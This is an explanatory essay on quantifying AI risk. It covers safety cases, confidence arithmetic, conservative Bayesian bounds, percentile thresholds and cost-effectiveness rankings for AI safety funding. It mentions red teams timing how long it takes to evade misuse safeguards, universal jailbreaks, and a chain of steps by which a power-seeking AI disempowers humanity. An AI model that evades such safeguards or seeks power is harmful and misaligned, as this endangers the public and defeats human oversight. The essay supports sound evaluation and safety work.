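*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of security advice that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that layers are necessary because no single technique guarantees sufficient safety. A company that accepts this argument still has to decide which layers to buy, and Gooen's table at least gives it figures it can dispute.

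Publishing the parameters and formulas also lets other people find mistakes. If the site had listed human review only as "85%, medium confidence", nobody could have discovered that the distribution and the interval disagree. SaferAI makes a similar case for its risk models in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, comparing them to the Reactor Safety Study. It expects the first estimates to be imperfect but hopes they will provoke specific disagreements that lead to better estimates. Distributions based on failure records did eventually replace the reactor study's estimates, but only after an official review and decades of data collection by a regulator. Gooen invites corrections from volunteers, which may not be enough.

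Public incident records are unlikely to fill the gap. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Incident Database Integration*, Gooen supposes 50 reported incidents over two years among 10,000 chatbots, or 0.25% per chatbot per year. He adds that the true number may be 5 to 20 times higher because many incidents go unreported, which would make the rate 1.25% to 5%. Even a complete list would contain only the errors that got through, and researchers also need the number that safeguards stopped to calculate a catch rate.

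Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology raises a more basic objection in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). Lohn accepts that distributions are better than point estimates, but argues that they impose a structure that is rarely justified when the main problem is ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. A reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is one third. But the evidence guarantees a star on only one side in six, and up to four sides could have one. Lohn would report the one sixth as "belief" and the four sixths as "plausibility", because the gap between them shows how much is unknown.

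The AI verifier's entry, Beta(70, 30), implies a 99.997% probability that the verifier catches more than half of all errors, yet Gooen labels the estimate an educated guess. Beta(7, 3), which has the same mean but only ten pseudo-observations, would lower that probability to 91%. Using fewer pseudo-observations therefore answers much of the objection. Lohn's alternative can also depend heavily on how experts' judgements are combined. In one of his examples, two standard rules for combining the same two experts' judgements give plausibilities of 4% and 32%. He is also mainly concerned with catastrophes that have never happened, whereas any company can plant errors and count how many its verifier catches.

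The stronger argument against publication is that people may copy the numbers without the warnings. The warning that the numbers are not validated is on a different page from the table, and the table ends with advice on which safeguards to buy at each budget. Giving the guesses a low weight would limit the damage. With Beta(8.5, 1.5), the entry for human review would still have a mean of 85%, but a company's first 20 trials would count for twice as much as the guess.

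## How sure an AI safety case has to be

A company that releases an AI system has to judge whether the system as a whole is safe enough, and its reasons usually combine test results, expert judgement and promises about what it will do later. A safety case sets out these reasons as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as "this chatbot adds no unacceptable risk of large-scale harm", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence. Some doubt remains about almost every claim, so whoever approves the release needs to know how likely the argument is to be wrong.

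### From evasion time to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The main claim is that the safeguards keep the added risk, measured as expected harm, below a threshold.

The developer pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. This produces a curve, rather than a block rate, showing how many requests the testers get answered after a given time spent evading the safeguards. The developer adds time for account bans, which a separate team tries to get around, and extrapolates the curve.

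A model then converts the time into expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the damage per success and the average probability of success. That probability rises with the time a novice invests. In the model, safeguards only delay success, but many novices give up before succeeding. The added risk is the expected harm with the assistant minus the expected harm without it.

Suppose 20 novices a year make an attempt, and those who persist long enough have a 5% chance of success. They need 40 weeks without AI and 10 weeks with an unguarded assistant. Evading the safeguards takes another 20 weeks.

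| | Time needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 weeks | 4% | 0.04 |
| Unguarded assistant | 10 weeks | 50% | 0.50 |
| Safeguarded assistant | 30 weeks | 10% | 0.10 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.46 successes a year and the safeguarded one 0.06, so the safeguards remove 87% of the added risk.

The red team's work provides only the 20 weeks of evasion time. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long novices persist and how often they succeed without AI. They also use tests of the assistant's capabilities to estimate how much the unguarded version would help. If 20% of novices, rather than 10%, would persist for 30 weeks, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.16 successes a year, nearly three times as many, even though the red team's results are the same.

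Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, such as the assumption that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They propose choosing cautious assumptions. But cautious estimates compound when they are multiplied together, so an analyst who doubles four of the inputs to be safe raises the result 16-fold. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and needlessly burdening companies.

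The case also depends on the developer keeping its promise to continue testing after release, and to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. In a simulation with example parameters, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after someone released a universal jailbreak, so a month was soon enough. A month would be too slow if a novice could cause the harm within days.

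### How doubts add up

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put a probability on such an argument using Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound. They then estimate the probability of each lowest-level claim, C, given its evidence, E, written P(C|E), and combine these probabilities to get one for the top claim.

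P(C|E), the probability of a claim given the evidence, can be high even when the evidence is weak. If experts were 93% sure of a claim before a test and 95% sure afterwards, most of their confidence comes from their earlier opinion. Assurance 2.0 therefore also compares P(C|E) with P(C), the probability before the evidence.

Suppose the case for a chatbot filter needs three claims to be true:

- The red team is at least as skilled as real attackers (95%).
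- The test requests cover the ways in which attackers could cause harm (90%).
- The company will fix any new jailbreak within a month (98%).

If the claims are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or 84%. Assurance 2.0 also includes a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each claim. These are 5%, 10% and 2%, a total of 17%, so the probability is at least 83%. This lower bound holds however the claims are related, although Barrett and colleagues write that it assumes independence. The probability also can't exceed 90%, the probability of the least certain claim.

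Dependence therefore matters much less here than it did for redundant pumps or layered AI safeguards, which fail only if every layer fails. An argument that needs every claim to be true fails if any claim is false, so it is slightly more likely to hold if its claims tend to be false together.

The number of claims is a bigger problem. Barrett and colleagues examined part of a safety case in which a developer claims it would detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five and shutting down the system within one more. For illustration, they gave these claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying these by the probabilities of four supporting assumptions, such as that no time is lost between the steps, gave 20% for the overall claim. Subtracting the sum of the doubts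 from 100% gave a lower bound below zero, which they rounded up to zero.

To be 95% sure of the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts. A full safety case has many more parts, and Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely hard to achieve.

The arithmetic also gives a more thorough case a lower total. If a reviewer of the filter's case notices a further assumption and is 98% sure of it, the total drops from 84% to 82%, even though the argument relied on that assumption all along. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the results by hand, and advise using them to compare arguments instead of taking the absolute values seriously. Practitioners are more sceptical. Of the 19 whose interviews Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

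A separate argument for the same conclusion can raise confidence. If two independent arguments each have an 84% chance of being right, there is a 97% chance that at least one is right. But two arguments that rely on the same red team or the same experts are not independent, so the gain may be small.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason a step in the argument may fail. It can contradict a claim, cast doubt on the evidence, or challenge the link between them. For example, a developer may have tested its emergency shutdown successfully, but its executives might not follow the procedure when a real shutdown would be expensive.

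Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves a claim unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. The developer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or explicitly accept a minor remaining doubt. This rule is useful when confidence is calculated by multiplying probabilities, because it prevents the developer from treating a serious objection as just another factor of 0.95.

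Developers are poorly placed to find defeaters in their own safety cases because they want the system to pass. Barrett and colleagues recommend reviewers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, including some from outside the company.

They also estimated how likely eight published defeaters are to hold, using a Delphi panel of 50 simulated experts, all run on one language model. Seven of the eight got probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. The estimates varied little when they repeated the procedure, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points, but this consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. In a separate check on 100 general forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than forecasters on the website Metaculus, but judging a company's future conduct may require a different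 skill.

Unforeseen kinds of attack are even harder to quantify. The developer can't test for them in advance, so the case relies on monitoring to detect them. If monitoring may miss some, the assessors have to estimate the harm from attacks they can't describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, meaning the ability to limit the damage from whatever happens.

### The worst case that fits a partial belief

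An assessor may be able to defend one statement about a failure rate but not a whole beta distribution. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of someone who is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Many distributions fit that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever one gives the most pessimistic answer. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and other software reliability researchers developed this method.

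Suppose the assessor is 1 − x sure that a safeguard's failure probability is below y, and wants to know the chance that it fails the next time someone relies on it. This chance is the mean of her distribution. To make the mean as high as the statement allows, we put the probability of 1 − x at y, the top of its range, and the remaining x at 1, where the safeguard always fails. The mean is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

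If she is 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, x is 0.05 and y is 0.01, so the chance of failure could be as high as 5.95%. Beta(1, 298) also gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, but its mean is only 0.33%. Most of this 18-fold difference comes from the remaining 5% of probability, which is all at certain failure in the worst case but mostly just above 1% in the beta distribution.

The formula also limits what a stronger claim can achieve. Lowering y from 1% to 0.1% reduces the worst case only to 5.1%, because the 5% doubt remains. To bring the worst case down to 1%, the assessor would have to be 99.1% sure that the rate is below 0.1%.

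The worst case assumes that a safeguard either fails less than 1% of the time or always fails, which hardly anyone believes. An assessor who finds this absurd can make the estimate less pessimistic by adding what she knows to the prior. If she is certain that the failure rate is below 10%, the worst case falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that as assessors specify more of the prior, the conservative result approaches the one from an ordinary beta prior.

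Test results also lower the worst case, but only up to a point. If the safeguard in the original example works in ten independent trials, the worst case falls from 5.95% to 1.2%, because the trials make very high failure rates implausible. But it will never fall below 1%, even after a million trials without a failure, because the assessor's statement is consistent with a rate of just under 1%. The objection is a serious one here, and the remedy is again for the assessor to state more of what she believes. If she is also 50% sure that the rate is below 0.01%, then 1,000 trials without a failure bring the worst case down to about 0.04%.

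*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the worst distribution for one question may be far too optimistic for another. Suppose the assessor keeps the distribution that puts 95% probability on a failure rate of 1% and 5% on a rate of 100%, and asks how sure she can be that the rate is no more than 1%. After one success she would be 100% sure, because a safeguard that always fails could not have worked. The worst distribution for this question puts the 5% just above a rate of 1%, and one success then leaves her confidence at 95%.

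### When the argument itself is wrong

The same reasoning applies to a whole safety case. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the actual risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report's argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand, the total risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible flaw, so a more precise calculation within the same argument would make almost no difference. The conservative bound is the special case in which catastrophe is certain if the argument is flawed, where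 x is the chance of a flaw and y is the calculated risk.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Even if the calculations are correct, the model may leave out something important or rest on an inadequate theory.

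When an argument gives a moderate estimate of risk, doubt about the argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than calculated. But when an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other estimate is higher, so doubt should raise the estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), on how courts should treat risky experiments, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, a figure that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

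The formula also gives a rough estimate of how sure a safety case has to be. Suppose society will tolerate a one in 10,000 chance per year of a particular catastrophe, and the risk is negligible if the safety argument is sound. The confidence needed then depends on how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument failed. The last column assumes an argument with seven independent, equally certain parts.

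| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Confidence needed in the argument | Confidence needed in each part |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.86% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 99.986% |
| 100% | 99.99% | 99.9986% |

Developers are unlikely to reach the lower rows through better arguments alone. They may do better by reducing the values in the first column, for example by limiting who can use the system or making sure they can shut it down quickly.

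### Thresholds based on a percentile

Clymer and colleagues compare an expected value with the threshold, so a system with a well-understood risk and one with a poorly understood risk can both pass. For biological risks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a percentile of the uplift ratio, which is an attacker's chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Safeguards would become mandatory if the 90th percentile of the simulated ratios exceeded a set value, such as 2. With a value of 2, a developer could avoid them only by being at least 90% sure that the AI system doesn't more than double the attacker's chance.

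Suppose two systems both have a lognormal uplift ratio with a median of 1.5, but one has been studied much more closely.

| | Error factor | Mean | 90th percentile | Chance that the ratio exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied system | 1.2 | 1.51 | 1.73 | 0.5% |
| Poorly studied system | 3 | 1.87 | 3.5 | 33% |

Both systems would pass a limit of 2 on the mean, but only the well-studied one would pass the same limit on the 90th percentile. The percentile limit thus gives developers a reason to collect more evidence. But it is also easier to pass with intervals that are too narrow, a common fault in expert judgement, and it doesn't reflect how bad the worst 10% of cases are. For a lognormal with an error factor above about 68, the mean is higher than the 90th percentile, so a limit on the mean is stricter. A regulator might therefore set limits on both.

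Anterola and colleagues present the rule as a target for now, because nobody has collected the expert estimates it needs. Those estimates would have to cover how much AI helps attackers overcome their main obstacles, which are physical ones and a lack of hands-on skill.

Their proposal for cyber risks is closer to practical use, but its statistical condition is weaker than it seems. The condition is met when an AI system completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network often enough for the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson interval to exceed zero. The lower end exceeds zero whenever there is at least one success, so a single lucky run is enough, even though they chose the condition to prevent this. With one success in ten attempts, the lower end is 0.25%. If it had to exceed 5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with two successes in ten, would not meet the condition (2.5%), while Anthropic's Claude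 Mythos Preview, with six in ten, would (26%).

The developers' thresholds, as Anterola and colleagues quote them, don't give a required probability. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's April 2026 policy calls for "a compelling argument" that the likelihood of catastrophic harm hasn't significantly increased. That month, the company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower of its two thresholds. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which suggests a mean. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes what a model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes applied stronger safeguards as a precaution when they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, but neither has said how low the probability must be for them to rule it out.

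One close result might have been read differently if the limit had applied to a stated percentile. In trials of how much AI helps people write biological protocols, Anthropic measured an uplift of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just under its limit of 2. The trials were small, and the published figure has no confidence interval. If 1.97 was the median of a lognormal distribution, the 90th percentile was above 2 unless the error factor was less than 1.02.

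## Ranking work against existential risk from AI

A safety case concerns one system and one decision. Funders who want to reduce existential risk from AI, the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently takes away people's control over their future, might have to choose between a research prize, a university course and a scientist's salary. Nobody can count the catastrophes each option prevents, so analysts multiply several guesses for each one and compare the results.

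### Research years per million dollars

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, published models of this kind in 2023. They estimate research output rather than the reduction in risk, because estimating the latter would require strong assumptions about how research makes AI safer. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), roughly a year's work today by a scientist of average ability on adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. Because the models count only research, they give no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists.

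For each participant in a programme, the output is

researcher type × ability × total over a 60-year career of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI).

The benefit is the output with the programme minus the output without it. For example, suppose a $100,000 programme raises the relevance of 100 researchers' work from 0 to 0.01 for 60 years, and the other factors are all 1. The programme then produces 100 × 0.01 × 60 = 60 QARYs, or 600 per million dollars.

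The main inputs for programmes aimed at working researchers are:

| Input | How it enters the model |
|---|---|
| Number of participants | A distribution that depends on the budget |
| Cost | An expected value, split into fixed and variable costs |
| Researcher type | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | 1 for everyone |
| Relevance of the topic | Adversarial robustness 1, trojans (hidden behaviour planted in a model) 10 |
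| Change in topic after a prize contest | 2% of research shifts to the more relevant topic |
| Time discount | Research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay |
| Productivity and chance of staying in AI | Curves over the career |

Only the first of these has a visible distribution. CAIS assigned single values to several of the most speculative inputs, such as the tenfold weights for professors and for research on trojans.

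The results differ by a factor of about 6,000:

| Programme | Cost | Expected QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
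| Course on machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, a rationality programme | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

For comparison, CAIS expected 84 QARYs from spending $500,000 on a year's work by a scientist with ten times the average ability. By this estimate, one $5,200 social event is worth nearly two years of that scientist's work. The event's value comes from tiny changes in what many people work on, spread over many years. Such changes would be very hard to detect afterwards.

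*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* acknowledges that most of the assumptions in its models came second-hand after "a short moment of thought". CAIS staff then adjusted them for consistency and redefined some parameters after outside practitioners had given their estimates. A reader who commented on the paper could not find the funded researchers' tenfold ability in the published parameter files, where every ability was 1.

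Some errors in the inputs hardly affect the ranking. The adjustments for productivity, staying in AI and time discounting reduced the estimates for the social event, the workshop and the prize each by a factor of about 14. But the time discount matters a great deal when comparing students with working researchers. CAIS values early research more because a small field is easier to influence. Someone who thinks the best safety research has to wait for more advanced AI might instead value research 20% more with each year of delay. For research done eight years from now, when a current undergraduate might finish a PhD, the values under these two views differ by a factor of 26.

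### Six uncertain factors

The results table contains only expected values (means). Calculating a median and a range would require a distribution for each factor. Suppose the benefit is the product of six independent lognormal factors, and the top of each factor's 90% range is ten times the bottom. Each factor then has an error factor of √10, or 3.2, and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.70. The variances of the logarithms add, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 0.70 × √6, or 1.71.

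The top of the product's 90% range is therefore about 280 times the bottom, and its mean is 4.3 times its median. If the median is 100 QARYs, the range runs from 6 to 1,700 and the mean is 430. As with estimates of yearly harm, the product will usually be close to lognormal even if the factors are not. If the errors in all six factors were perfectly correlated, the top of the range would be a million times the bottom.

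The lognormal also takes only positive values, so an analyst has to add the possibility of harm separately. The CAIS formula does allow negative benefits. A programme does harm if it draws researchers away from more useful work, and a course on AI safety might train people who go on to make AI more dangerous. If there is a 20% chance that a programme does as much harm as it would otherwise do good, its expected benefit falls by 40%.

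### Whether to rank by the mean or the median

Suppose one project will certainly produce 10 units of benefit. Another has a median benefit of 5 units, with the same uncertainty as the six-factor product. The second project's mean benefit is about 22 units, but it has only a 34% chance of doing better than the first.

A funder who wants the largest total benefit should choose by the mean. If she backs a hundred projects of the second kind and their errors are independent, a few large successes will probably raise the average well above 10. However, projects on existential risk share many errors. If all hundred assume that researchers have 20 years to prepare, but they turn out to have only five, most of the projects will achieve less than expected, and spreading the money will give much less protection.

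Half of the mean of the six-factor product comes from the highest 4% of outcomes. Widening each factor's range from tenfold to twentyfold leaves the median unchanged but raises the mean from 4.3 to 12 times the median. Ranking by the mean can therefore favour a project simply because nobody has studied it closely.

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that compares charitable causes, found that the long-run expected value of reducing existential risk in its own model depended mostly on extreme values of a handful of deeply uncertain inputs. The model repeatedly draws random values for its inputs and combines them, but Rethink Priorities considers it inadequate for definitive comparisons between causes.

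In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that divides donations between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its analysis covers uncertainty about moral weights, time discounting and attitudes to risk, which determine how much a small chance of an enormous benefit should count. The model compares whole funds, using estimates for the projects they support. Rethink Priorities could include only funds with enough data to model their cost-effectiveness, so the funds it left out are not necessarily less cost-effective.

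The mean is a good guide only if the funder believes the upper tail of the distribution. Often nobody chose that tail deliberately, because it results from multiplying the distributions that experts gave for separate factors.

### Dividing one range by another

The Longterm Wiki's *Intervention Effectiveness Matrix*, last updated in February 2026, shows how rankings can also go wrong when analysts compare two ranges. Its summary is labelled as written by a language model. The page is useful here as an example of the arithmetic, but not as evidence about which interventions work.

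The matrix puts the cost of reducing risk by 1% at $0.5–3.5 million for one group of interventions and $13–40 million for another. It gives the first group's advantage as "4–80x". The 4 comes from dividing the second group's lowest cost by the first group's highest (13/3.5), and the 80 from dividing the second group's highest cost by the first group's lowest (40/0.5).

These are the most extreme ratios the two ranges allow. To find the likely ones, suppose both ranges are 90% intervals of lognormal distributions. Their medians are $1.3 million and $22.8 million, so the median ratio is 17. The 90% interval for the ratio then depends on how the errors are related:

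| Relation between the two errors | 90% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| Both costs are too high or too low together | 11 to 26 |
| Independent | 5.6 to 53 |
| One cost is too high whenever the other is too low | 3.7 to 80 |

The published range is a 90% interval only in the last case, and that case is an odd one to assume for two estimates from the same source. If the same method produced both, some of their errors probably cancel.

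The mean of a cost ratio also depends on which cost is the numerator. With independent errors, the mean ratio of the second group's cost to the first's is 22. The mean of the inverse ratio is 0.073, which suggests a 14-fold advantage for the first group. A donor with a fixed budget should instead compare the expected risk reduction per million dollars, which is 0.90% for the first group and 0.046% for the second, a 19-fold advantage.

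Even a correct ratio might not show where to spend the next dollar. The Longterm Wiki summary describes a "critical misallocation" because methods that train models on human ratings receive over $400 million, while interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, receives $52 million despite its higher estimated effectiveness. But those effectiveness estimates describe each field as a whole. Another million dollars might achieve little in either field if, for example, there were too few people to hire.

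### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an analyst's estimates are correct on average, with no tendency to be too high or too low. The estimate for the option that comes out on top will still be too high on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It follows from three facts:

1. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best.
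2. The estimate for the truly best option is correct on average, so the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as that option's true value.
3. The chosen option cannot be worth more than the truly best one.

On average, then, the top-ranked option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if errors can ever rank a worse option first. The same selection effect exaggerates the benefit of cameras at junctions chosen after a bad year.

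If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, the average excess is 1.54 standard deviations. When each estimate is a product of guesses, these errors are in its logarithm, so the highest estimate is too high by a factor. If the programmes are equally good and each estimate is as uncertain as the six-factor product, the highest is typically about 14 times too high with ten programmes and about 74 times too high with a hundred.

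A longer list therefore gives a funder more chances both to find something good and to be misled. If some estimates are less reliable than others, they tend to end up at the top and bottom of the list. The social event may be the best of the CAIS programmes, but its top ranking is itself a reason to expect its true value to be lower than 29,000 QARYs per million dollars.

### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

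Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar proposal for charities in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). Both apply Bayes' rule before comparing the options.

If the prior and the estimate's error are both normal on the logarithmic scale, the weight on the estimate is

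prior variance / (prior variance + error variance).

Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the estimate's error has one of 1.0. The weight is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. A project that looks ten times as good as the typical one is then probably about 10^0.2, or 1.6, times as good. The result depends heavily on how widely the analyst thinks projects really vary:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Weight on the estimate | Tenfold advantage becomes | Thousandfold advantage becomes |
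|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.6-fold | 4-fold |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 2 | 80% | 6.3-fold | 250-fold |

In each row the error has a standard deviation of 1.0, so shrinking changes the size of an advantage but not the order of the projects. The order can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the typical project is worth 1 unit and the prior has a standard deviation of 1. A speculative project has an estimate of 100 with an error standard deviation of 2, and a well-studied one has an estimate of 20 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. After shrinking, the speculative project has a median of 2.5 and the well-studied one has a median of 11.

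Shrinking also settles much of the dispute about means and medians. Without the prior, the speculative project's mean would be 739, compared with 23 for the well-studied one. With the prior, the speculative project's mean is 3.7 and the well-studied one's is 12, so the mean and median give the same order. The speculative project's mean falls so far because it depended on values that the prior makes very unlikely.

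Finding a source for the prior is much harder. A medical charity can look up the results of many earlier health programmes, but work on existential risk has no comparable record, because nobody has measured how much any past programme reduced the chance of catastrophe.

An analyst could try to estimate the prior from the list of programmes, much as Hauer's method does from similar road junctions. The logarithms of the seven estimates in the CAIS table have a variance of 8.7. If each estimate had the error of the six-factor product, error would account for 2.9 of this, leaving 5.8 for real differences between programmes. Each estimate would then get a weight of 66%, and the social event's apparent cost-effectiveness advantage over the prize would shrink from 74-fold to 17-fold. With the narrower prior (standard deviation 0.5), it would shrink to 1.4-fold.

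The 17-fold figure is probably too high. CAIS used the same framework for all seven programmes, and a mistake in how it values students relative to professors would look like a real difference between the programmes. But the choice of 0.5 is not based on any data.

The prior's shape matters too. A lognormal prior gives almost no chance to a project that is a thousand times better than the typical one, unless the prior is very wide. Someone who thinks a few neglected opportunities are that good would use a prior with a heavier upper tail, which shrinks very high estimates less. CAIS's argument that early researchers can shape a young field is one reason to expect such opportunities. A prior based on older, more crowded fields might understate how likely they are.

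An analyst also risks counting the same doubt twice. Experts who chose cautious inputs because most projects disappoint have already used some of the prior information, so shrinking their estimate again would make it too low. The analyst can ask the experts what they took into account, then repeat the ranking with several priors. If the order changes, the analyst should tell the funder which assumption produced the preferred order.

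### A survey of the risk itself

The value of these interventions also depends on how large the risk is. A programme that removes 1% of the risk is worth ten times as much if the risk is 10% as if it is 1%. The Future Fund, a charitable fund, put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI were developed. In 2022, a health economist responding to the fund's essay contest argued that standard estimates of the risk were misleading because they ignored the uncertainty in each step.

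The essay used a chain of steps from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. For a catastrophe to occur, among other things, people must have strong incentives to build advanced AI, safe systems must be harder to build than unsafe ones, and a system that seeks power must succeed in disempowering humanity. Carlsmith himself estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%.

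The economist asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. A computer then chose one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. The method came from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it in 2018 to study why we see no signs of alien civilisations.

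About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while around 5% were at 50% or more. The distribution is lopsided because each risk is a product of probabilities, so one low probability keeps it low even if the others are high. If four steps each have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, the product is 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% does not raise it.

The headline estimate was 1.6%, far below the Future Fund's 15%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by converting each simulated risk to odds, averaging the logarithms of those odds and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same simulations was about 9.6%.

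Critics of the geometric mean gave an example like this. Your chance of winning a game is either 1% or 49%, and both are equally likely. You gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. Your overall chance of winning is the ordinary mean, 25%, so on average you gain $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 9% chance, which would lead you to refuse a profitable game.

Each simulated risk here is supposed to represent a way the world might be, so the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean over those possibilities. The geometric mean is better suited to combining forecasts from different people, and some comparisons of past forecasts have favoured it for that purpose. The economist only weakly preferred the geometric mean and considered the whole distribution more important than either average.

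Another dispute was about mixing different people's answers, which SaferAI's cyber model avoids by sampling one expert at a time. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 10% probability and another gives each 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a simulation instead draws one of their answers at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%.

In the survey, both choices affected the result:

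| How the answers were combined | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed between people at each step | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the ordinary mean, but the choice of average makes a larger difference. Almost all of the gap between 17.3% and 1.6% comes from mixing different people's answers and taking the geometric mean.

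Neither choice accounts for the possibility that the chain of steps is wrong. In the model, catastrophe happens only if every step does. If there were three independent routes to catastrophe, each with the same distribution of risk, the chance that all three risks were below 3% would be about one in eight, compared with one in two for a single route. The economist tried a version with four steps instead of six and found fewer worlds with very low risk, but that version still had only one route.

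### What an intervention can change

A wide distribution of risk might seem to make safety work less valuable. If we probably live either in a safe world or in a doomed one, our efforts may make no difference. One critic of the essay showed why this does not follow from the distribution alone. Each of these three descriptions gives a total risk of 10%:

- The risk is equally likely to be 9.9% or 10.1%.
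- It is equally likely to be 1% or 19%.
- There is a 10% chance that it is 99.1% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%.

An intervention that halves the risk, however large that risk is, removes five percentage points in all three cases. Its value changes if it works only in some of the worlds. In the third case, most of the danger is in worlds where catastrophe is almost certain, so work that helps only in less dangerous worlds would achieve little. But if people can influence which of the two worlds they end up in, the third case offers the most to gain.

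Suppose a quarter of survey respondents think it is easy to make advanced AI safe and the rest think it is almost impossible. They may disagree about a fact of engineering that no programme can change, or about who will develop the technology, and their answers do not show which. If careless companies could build it, a law limiting development to companies with strong safety teams might move the world from the dangerous case to the safe one. A model should therefore put the facts an intervention cannot change in one distribution, and calculate the intervention's effect separately for each value in that distribution.

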